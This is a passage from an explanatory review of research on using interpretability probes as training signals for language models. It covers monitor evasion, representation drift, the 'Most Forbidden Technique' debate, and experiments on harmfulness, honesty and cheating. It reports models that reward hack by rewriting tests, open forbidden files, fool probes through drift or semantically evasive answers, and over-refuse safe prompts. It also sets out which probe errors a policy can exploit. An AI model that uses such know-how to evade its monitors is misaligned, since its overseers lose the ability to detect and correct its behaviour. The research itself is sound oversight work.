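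The pattern of errors is the most likely reason. The 70% monitor missed cheats at random, so the policy could learn nothing from a miss. The same cheat would still get caught 70% of the time on the next attempt. But a cheat that the probe missed would get through again. Random flags also make the reward noisier, though, which may slow all learning, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the lack of a pattern.

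The language model monitor's errors did have patterns. An explanation followed the code in 5% of cheating responses without monitoring and 29% with it, and the monitor was slightly more likely to miss such responses. Each feature of this kind correlated only weakly with the monitor's mistakes. Other language models shared some of the same weaknesses. In the three runs examined, accuracy fell by 43 points for the language model used in training and by 30 to 34 points for three others not used in training.

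The formula also suggests that cheating is less advantageous when problems are easier, because p is higher. When Wong and colleagues switched from training problems of which the model could initially solve 20% to a set of which it could solve 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%.

### Stronger penalties

When a policy cheats despite a penalty, the obvious response is to increase the penalty. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution. They also varied the threshold for flagging and tried penalties proportional to the probe's score. To compare these set-ups, they divided the average penalty in the first 20 updates by the rest of the reward.

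Larger penalties on this measure were associated with fewer failed runs (a correlation of −0.65), and weak penalties did not reduce cheating at all. Larger penalties were also associated with more drift, but that correlation was only −0.24, so penalty size explains about 6% of the variation in drift between runs.

The strongest set-up, a double penalty proportional to the score, was the most informative about the probe, and 40% of its runs collapsed. When a run collapsed, the policy stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote useless answers that the probe scored as innocent, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. Drift in the collapsed runs averaged −0.62, more than twice its usual size. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed.

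One run shows that a policy can learn to evade a probe without cheating. Wong and colleagues lowered the probe's threshold so far that it flagged about 60% of responses early in training, all of them false alarms. The policy never learned to cheat, but its activations drifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe then caught only 48% of a stored set of cheating responses, down from 89%. This drift was not visible in the policy's outputs, and if the policy had started to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half of the cheating.

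### Dropping flagged responses

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalising them. Screening with the probe stopped drift completely. A likely reason is that the policy gets less information when a flagged response no longer counts against the behaviour that produced it.

Screening did not stop semantic evasion. It removes the cheats that the probe catches, but the cheats that the probe misses still earn the full reward, so the policy learns from them. Screening with the language model was no better than penalising.

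When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every response that met their definition of cheating, the policy still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. A response met the definition only if it passed its own fake tests and failed the real ones. Responses that rewrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data, as did failed attempts at cheating, so training continued to reinforce rewriting the tests.

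The other two tasks show how little the error rate says about the outcome. In both, Wong and colleagues combined screening with a lower threshold and easier training examples. These are the results for the probes:

| | Medical questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in advance tests | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Cheating caught in advance tests | 75% | 68% |
| False alarms in advance tests | 48% | 32% |
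| Fall in cheating compared with no monitor | 22.4 points | 9 points |

The medical probe ranked responses only a little better than chance and flagged almost half of the honest ones. It still reduced agreement with patients' mistakes to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, while the policy's medical performance fell by only 1.2 points. The biography probe scored slightly better in advance but had little effect. It caught 68% of cheating in the advance test, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged as the policy learned to invent facts. Screening had prevented drift on the programming task, so the policy probably found kinds of invention that the probe already missed. The tasks differ in many other ways, though, and this compares only two probes.

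### A better measure than the error rate

A probe's error rate counts every mistake equally, but a policy can exploit some mistakes much more than others. Consider any group of similar responses, such as those that end with an explanation. The group's usefulness to a policy depends on b, the probe's average error on the group, and q, the probability that the original model writes a response in the group. Positive and negative errors within the group cancel out, so b is large only if the error is systematic. Moving entirely to such responses gives a divergence of ln(1/q) from the original model, so if q is small, the policy would have to diverge too far to exploit the error fully.

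The phrase in the earlier example has b = 4 and q = 0.01, so it is very easy to exploit. Random errors have a b of about zero for every group. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found has a fairly large b, but its q is so small that a policy would almost never write it.

A small test can miss a probe error that a policy reaches in training. If the policy initially produces a group of responses with probability q = 1/10,000, a test on 1,000 responses has less than a 10% chance of including one. At that rate, a training run with 102,400 responses should include about ten, and if they earn higher rewards, later updates will make them more common. Training can also reach a very rare kind of response in stages, if each stage scores a little better than the last.

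### What a developer can test beforehand

Choosing the best of n responses is the most direct test of semantic evasion. A developer samples responses from the starting model, keeps the ones that the probe scores highest, and has a separate judge rate their quality. If the score keeps rising as n grows while quality levels off, the probe has errors that a policy in training can reach. Testing with 256 responses covers a divergence of about 4.5 nats from the starting model, and a long training run may go further. The test also requires a judge whose mistakes differ from the probe's. The drop in accuracy of the language models that had played no part in the training shows that a second monitor may share the probe's mistakes.

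Tests that change one feature at a time can estimate b. Kramár and colleagues' probes missed cyberattacks hidden in stories, and some truth probes score false answers that ignore an instruction too highly. Both are systematic errors of this kind. But an average over random edits can be misleading, because a policy could learn to repeat whichever edit lowered the score most. In David and colleagues' experiment, for example, typing errors near the end of a message lowered detection. A developer should therefore report the effect of the worst type of edit as well as the average, along with how often the model writes that way without prompting.

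Automated attacks on the probe's input are less informative by themselves, because most of the strings they find may be ones the policy would never write. They do show that an error exists, and often that it is large. Calculating each string's probability under the starting model would show which of them matter.

No test on inputs can measure representation drift, because the model's weights stay fixed during the test. A developer can rule drift out by reading a frozen copy. Otherwise the only way to estimate it is to train a policy for a while and compare the probe's scores on its activations with the scores that the original model's activations get for the same text. (Refitting the probe during training changes the problem, because the policy then faces a moving target.)

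Even a trial run does not fully predict the next one. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on cheating responses from three of their unmonitored programming runs. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe as a penalty, the policy neither cheated nor drifted. In seven other runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted by 0.32, at least as much as those of the probe trained on unrelated data.

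## The dispute over whether a probe can safely serve as a training signal

Some researchers think developers should never train on a probe's score, because a policy can exploit the probe's errors. Others reply that every training signal has errors, and that only experiments can show how much harm a probe's errors do. Several groups had run such experiments by late 2026. Some of the experiments made models more honest or less harmful, and one badly damaged its model's accuracy.

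### The rule and the reply

In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called training on a monitor "The Most Forbidden Technique". *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique?* (Long, 2025) quotes his argument. A model produces an output X by some method M, such as written reasoning, and the developer analyses M with a technique T to learn what the model is doing. Mowshowitz argued that the developer may train on X, but never on M or T. He wrote that training on T is "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking", and that the developer soon becomes unable to tell what the model is doing when it matters most.

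The argument against using a probe as a training signal is that the model will learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better, and that the monitor will stop working. Either prediction could come true without the other. A model might really improve while its activations shift to where the probe no longer works, or it might keep misbehaving in ways that a newly trained probe can detect.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?*, a forum post, compares the danger of training against a detection tool to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the tool catches, but it also produces new ones, and those the tool misses are the ones that last. The post would allow such training if the developer runs its safety evaluations on a version of the model from before the training and trusts the new version no more than the old one. But evaluating the old version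 can't reveal a fault that the model picked up later.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on the monitoring experiments with Wong and Engels, replied in February 2026 that the subject deserves research. He argued that all training optimises a proxy for what the developer wants. Developers accept this for a model's behaviour, and he saw no reason in principle to forbid it for the model's internals. He added that some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than only because someone is watching.

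Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as a test set, a check that is never used in training. Nanda agreed that training on it could ruin the check, but he didn't think it was reliable enough yet to count on, since he knew of no lie detector that he trusted. He was defending research on the method, and did not know whether frontier developers should use it.

He also argued that evasion might not happen, because training tends to find the easiest way to a higher reward. If the only way to do well is to defeat the probe, the probe has to be very robust. But if good behaviour earns almost as much as defeating the probe, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn.

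Long pointed out a practical difficulty with the rule. In a reasoning model, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer alone also changes the reasoning. Long reports that other researchers later confirmed this when they penalised a phrase in a model's answers and it disappeared from the reasoning too. Activations also come from these weights and can drift in training that never uses a probe, so following the rule doesn't guarantee that a monitor will keep working.

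Much of the dispute is thus about two factual questions: whether a model learns to evade a probe more easily than it learns to behave well, and whether a developer can still build a working monitor after training with that probe.

### Training directly through a probe

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) did almost exactly what the rule forbids. They gave the model no reward for good answers, and the probe was the only source of information about harm or dishonesty. They backpropagated through the probe, so each weight update could change the activations directly.

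At every step the model wrote responses, and a probe gave each token a score z, with positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest. The training program then lowered

average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

The first part is zero only when z is −1 or less, so the activation has to be on the good side of the boundary by some margin. The second part, weighted by β, is the divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's on ordinary, harmless exchanges. It discourages the model from losing its other abilities. Some runs summed the penalties from several probes at one layer, and some used probes with curved boundaries.

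For harmfulness, Libon and colleagues trained two small models that complied with most harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. Another model rated the harmfulness of their answers to 100 harmful prompts from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept the probes frozen, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed at or above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. Harmfulness fell much further when they updated the probes after every training step. When Fel and colleagues reran the experiment with updated linear probes, it fell from about 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama.

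The models got past the frozen probe by shifting their activations for harmful and harmless text together in the direction that lowered the score, until both were on the "harmless" side of the boundary. For example, if harmful tokens score 2 and harmless ones −2, their losses are 3 and 0, or 1.5 on average. If every activation shifts so that its score drops by 3, the scores become −1 and −5, and the loss is zero although the model's answers are as harmful as before. A probe refitted on labelled examples would put its boundary halfway between the groups, at −3 on the old scale. The scores would return to 2 and −2 and the loss to 1.5, so the shift would not lower the loss, though writing harmless text still would.

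Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for honesty, using probes fitted to examples in which a model had been told to lie or to be honest. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of curved probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Scores on general knowledge, maths and following instructions stayed about the same.

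The answers suggest a real change in behaviour. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote it, while the trained one objected that the claim was false. The exact scores are less certain. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers also used scores on the same prompts to choose which version of the model to analyse, which favours versions that scored well by chance.

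The training was also short, with 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and 16 prompts per update. That is at most 800 prompts, compared with 102,400 scored attempts in one of Wong and colleagues' runs. The comparison understates the optimization pressure, because updates calculated through the probe carry much more information per response. Still, it is unclear from these experiments what a long run would do.

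### What the less harmful models wrote

The models trained against harmfulness seldom learned to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers to harmful prompts in the versions that Libon and colleagues selected. Some answers changed the subject to something harmless, and others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially of Mistral's, were disrupted text, such as endless repetition. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

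A probe's score doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The training pushed activations away from the harmful side, and the model picks its next word from those same activations, so it isn't surprising that the text sometimes broke down. The answers in the honesty runs stayed coherent and relevant, though.

Libon and colleagues caution that they did not test their method against attacks adapted to it, and that attacks optimised against similar defences have succeeded.

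They also compared the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and uses no probe. On Mistral, the probes gave a better balance of safety and usefulness when training data was scarce, but DPO caught up at 5,000 pairs. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, DPO reduced harmfulness less than the probes did, to 0.25 on Mistral, but barely affected the original harmfulness probe, whose AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.86. This supports Mowshowitz's advice to train on outputs, at least where a developer has enough good examples and can judge the outputs.

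### Whether a monitor survives

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the models. On held-out examples, the new harmfulness probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. The new honesty probes had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original models. New harmfulness probes worked just as well even on the models that had evaded a frozen one. They conclude that, in their setting, training on a probe doesn't prevent later monitoring.

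Whether that answers Mowshowitz depends on whether the developer needs the original probe to keep working or can train a new one. Fel and colleagues tested the original probe, the one a developer would already have, and found that its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they updated the training probe during the run. A uniform shift like the one in the worked example would not have changed the AUC, so by then the original probe had lost much of its ability to rank harmful answers above safe ones, as well as a usable threshold. After 400 updates on Mistral, its AUC was 0.30, which means that it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

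Fel and colleagues traced the damage to the updates calculated through the probe. When they used the same probe only to compute a reward, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they added a loss that passed through the probe to a training method that had left it largely intact, the AUC fell by 0.15 on Mistral (to 0.67) and by 0.10 on Llama (to 0.74). These were single runs, but the results are all consistent with this explanation.

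A developer needs labelled examples to fit a new probe, and these are easy to find for harmful text but much harder to find for lies that a model tells for its own purposes. In the honesty results, new probes were almost perfect on the kind of instructed lie they had been trained on, but their AUC on MASK was only 0.69 to 0.72. The AUC for the original model was 0.73, so training the model had weakened detection only slightly, but detection was already weak.

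The main harmfulness tests also used answers from an existing dataset rather than the trained models' own answers. They show that the model still represents harm in text someone else wrote. If the model has learned to write a kind of harmful text that the labelled data doesn't cover, a new probe could miss it and still score 0.87 on the old examples.

Nanda was more worried about probes that a developer keeps refitting, because refitting might push the model to stop representing the property in any form that a simple probe can detect. Fel and colleagues produced this effect in a small artificial network. At regular intervals during training, they removed the direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When removals were 20 or more steps apart, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could detect. When they were ten or fewer steps apart, a linear probe explained at most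 1.4% of the feature's variation, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network's 80% accuracy showed that it was still using the feature, since it could have reached at most 65% without it.

Language models have not shown this change so far. In Fel and colleagues' longer runs, a nonlinear probe improved on a new linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04. When Libon and colleagues trained a new probe from scratch after every update, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers, which hints at the effect. Removing a direction is harsher than penalising it, which may be why the artificial network changed so much more. The runs on language models were also short enough that a slower change could have been missed.

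### Penalising a forbidden shortcut

Fel and colleagues call this kind of training expression shaping, because it teaches a model to express an unwanted concept less in its text or activations. (They also train models to rely on a concept less when making decisions, which is a different aim. A model has to recognise harm in order to refuse a harmful request.)

Their clearest test used a number puzzle called Countdown, in which Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A second file held the exact number, but the model was instructed not to open it. The model could also earn full reward honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

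With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then added a penalty based on the highest score a probe gave any token in the attempt. They tested three versions of the penalty. Two used the policy's own activations, one treating the score as a plain number and the other calculating updates through the probe. The third used the activations of a separate frozen model that read the policy's text. All three nearly eliminated the cheating, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Screening out the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

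These results are convincing because the measure of cheating was a record of which files the model opened, which a shift in activations could not alter. The improvement also carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on. The original model opened a forbidden file of best moves in 30% of these puzzles, and the model with ordinary Countdown training did so in 99%. The models trained with a probe did so in at most 0.4%.

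The original probe performed as it had in the harmfulness runs. When the researchers calculated updates through it, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cheating and on honest attempts) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates, where guessing would give 0.5. With the other two methods, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every stage with all three methods. One run can therefore test both of Mowshowitz's predictions, and only one held, since the original monitor failed but the behaviour improved.

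Wong and colleagues' policies had mostly kept cheating despite a probe penalty, on programming problems they often could not solve honestly. Countdown had an honest method that was easy to learn and received just as much reward. Nanda expected a probe to work in that situation. The two studies also used different models and probes, so they don't prove that the honest alternative caused the different results.

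### Rewarding corrections

Prasad and colleagues used probes to teach something that is expensive to check, the correction of false claims in long answers. One pair of probes finds factual claims in Gemma 3 12B's answer and estimates which are false. For each suspect claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response. Its reward is

legibility × relevance × probe score

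The original Gemma model judges the first two by reading the response. The score comes from a probe for successful retractions or one for successful corrections, depending on which the model attempted. Both probes are small and attention-based, so they aren't linear. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Because the three terms are multiplied, an illegible response gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly.

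The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but that figure describes a whole system. The monitoring probes have to run while the model writes, the model drafts 32 responses to each suspect claim, the reward probes help to choose among them, and the system inserts the chosen one into the answer. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
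| Inserted corrections lead to fewer false claims later in the answer | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections deal with existing false claims | 13 |

Without inserted corrections, the trained model achieved a 31% reduction. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with monitoring probes and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from using probes to monitor the answer, which nobody in this dispute objects to, and a smaller part came from using them as a reward.

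The 10-point improvement seems real. The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer, and another model that compared its answers with the original's rated neither clearly better. The method's main attraction is its low cost. Computing the rewards for 300 updates cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using a large model with web search would have cost about $344,000. That large model also labelled the probes' training data and carried out the final evaluation, so errors in its labels could again have gone unnoticed.

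Prasad et al. and Fel et al. mostly work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in training with them. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simple versions of training through a probe teach the model to fool the probe, but defends rewards that a probe computes from a frozen copy of the model. It suggests that developers could train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. That would help only if the two sets make different mistakes, and two probes fitted to the same labels probably don't.

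### Higher scores without better results

In two smaller studies, the score rose but performance did not improve. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested Octo, a robot-control model, in simulation. Some internal features found by a sparse autoencoder were associated with success at the task. The study sampled several action sequences and had the robot carry out the one with the highest feature score. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in one of four trials, the same as with random choices. Without this intervention, Octo succeeded in all four.

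The study had only four trials, and it involved no training, so the model had no chance to learn evasion. Sampling sequences and choosing among them at random had also already disrupted a working controller. But the study does show how a feature that accompanies success can be useless as a target to maximise, even without any change in the activations.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project, found a sharper contrast in a very small language model. On Countdown puzzles with an exact answer checker, a linear probe predicted whether a solution was correct with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the probe served as the training reward, accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points, because the model learned stylistic features that had accompanied correct solutions in the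 probe's training data.

Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's result prevented the collapse, because wrong solutions then received almost no reward, whatever their style. The combined reward didn't significantly improve accuracy over the checker alone. The probe was safe as a training signal when paired with an exact checker, but developers have the least need for a probe when they already have such a checker.

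### What the successes have in common

| Experiment | Updates calculated through the probe? | Probe reads | Probe refitted during training? | Independent measure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libon, frozen probe | Yes | Policy | No | Another model's rating | Still harmful |
| Libon, updated probe | Yes | Policy | Yes | Another model's rating | Less harmful, more honest |
| Fel, Countdown | In one version | Policy or frozen model | No | Files opened | Cheating almost gone |
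| Fel, harmfulness reward | No | Policy or frozen copy | Only when reading the policy | Another model's rating | Much less harmful, more refusals |
| Prasad | No | Frozen copy | No | Larger model with web search | Fewer false claims |
| Yeung | No | Policy | No | Exact checker | Much less accurate |
| Robot study | No training | Robot model | No | Task success | No better than random choice |

Whether training passes gradients through the probe predicts whether the original probe still works afterwards, but not whether the model's behaviour improves. Libon and colleagues improved behaviour using gradients through the probe, while Yeung and Ramaswamy damaged it without using them. A frozen probe reading the policy's own activations failed as a training signal for harmfulness but worked for Countdown, where the model also had a task reward that it could earn honestly.

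A frozen copy prevents drift in the reward but not semantic evasion. In the harmfulness runs, the selected models trained with a frozen copy were less harmful than those trained through an updated probe, but they refused more of XSTest's safe prompts (14% to 20%, compared with 2% to 10%). The probe reward had again favoured a behaviour that usually goes with harmlessness, in this case refusal, and only the separate test on safe prompts revealed the excess refusals.

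An independent measure of whether training worked matters more than any of the training choices, because the probe's own score looks the same whether training succeeds or fails. Libon and colleagues' frozen probes reached a loss of zero on models that still wrote harmful answers, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought the training had fully succeeded.

### What refitting repairs

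Refitting a probe corrects for changes in the activations. If training multiplies every activation by the same invertible matrix, a refit can compensate exactly, so that each text gets the score the original probe gave it before training. Drift then no longer improves the score, but the refitted probe keeps any error the original probe made on a text. In this simple case, a perfectly refitted probe gives the same scores as the original probe reading a frozen copy of the model. Both methods correct for drift, but neither addresses semantic evasion.

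Real drift is more complicated, and a refit won't recover exactly the same probe. But Libon and colleagues refitted their harmfulness probes on the same 1,500 labelled answers throughout. If harmful answers in that set usually contain alarming words, the same correlation could lead each new probe to rely on those words. One of their own examples suggests that this happened. The Llama model answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe, and a newly fitted probe scored the word "bomb" highest in the recipe. The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but it may equally mean that the refitted probe still fails to distinguish a dangerous subject from a dangerous request.

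The honesty labels carry a similar risk because they record whether someone told the model to lie. A probe that has learned to detect that instruction will learn to detect it again each time it is refit. The gains on MASK, where the prompts apply pressure in other ways, are evidence that the effect of the training extends beyond explicit instructions to lie, but they don't show that the probe would detect a lie nobody asked for.

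To remove these shared errors, a developer needs new information as well as new probe weights. The most direct source is the policy's own recent answers, labelled by a judge that didn't help label the first set. Answers that the probe scores as good and the judge scores as bad are especially useful, because they would show whether the policy has found a kind of harmful answer that the probe misses. Collecting these examples takes more work than refitting on old data, and there may be none to collect where the judge doesn't know the truth.
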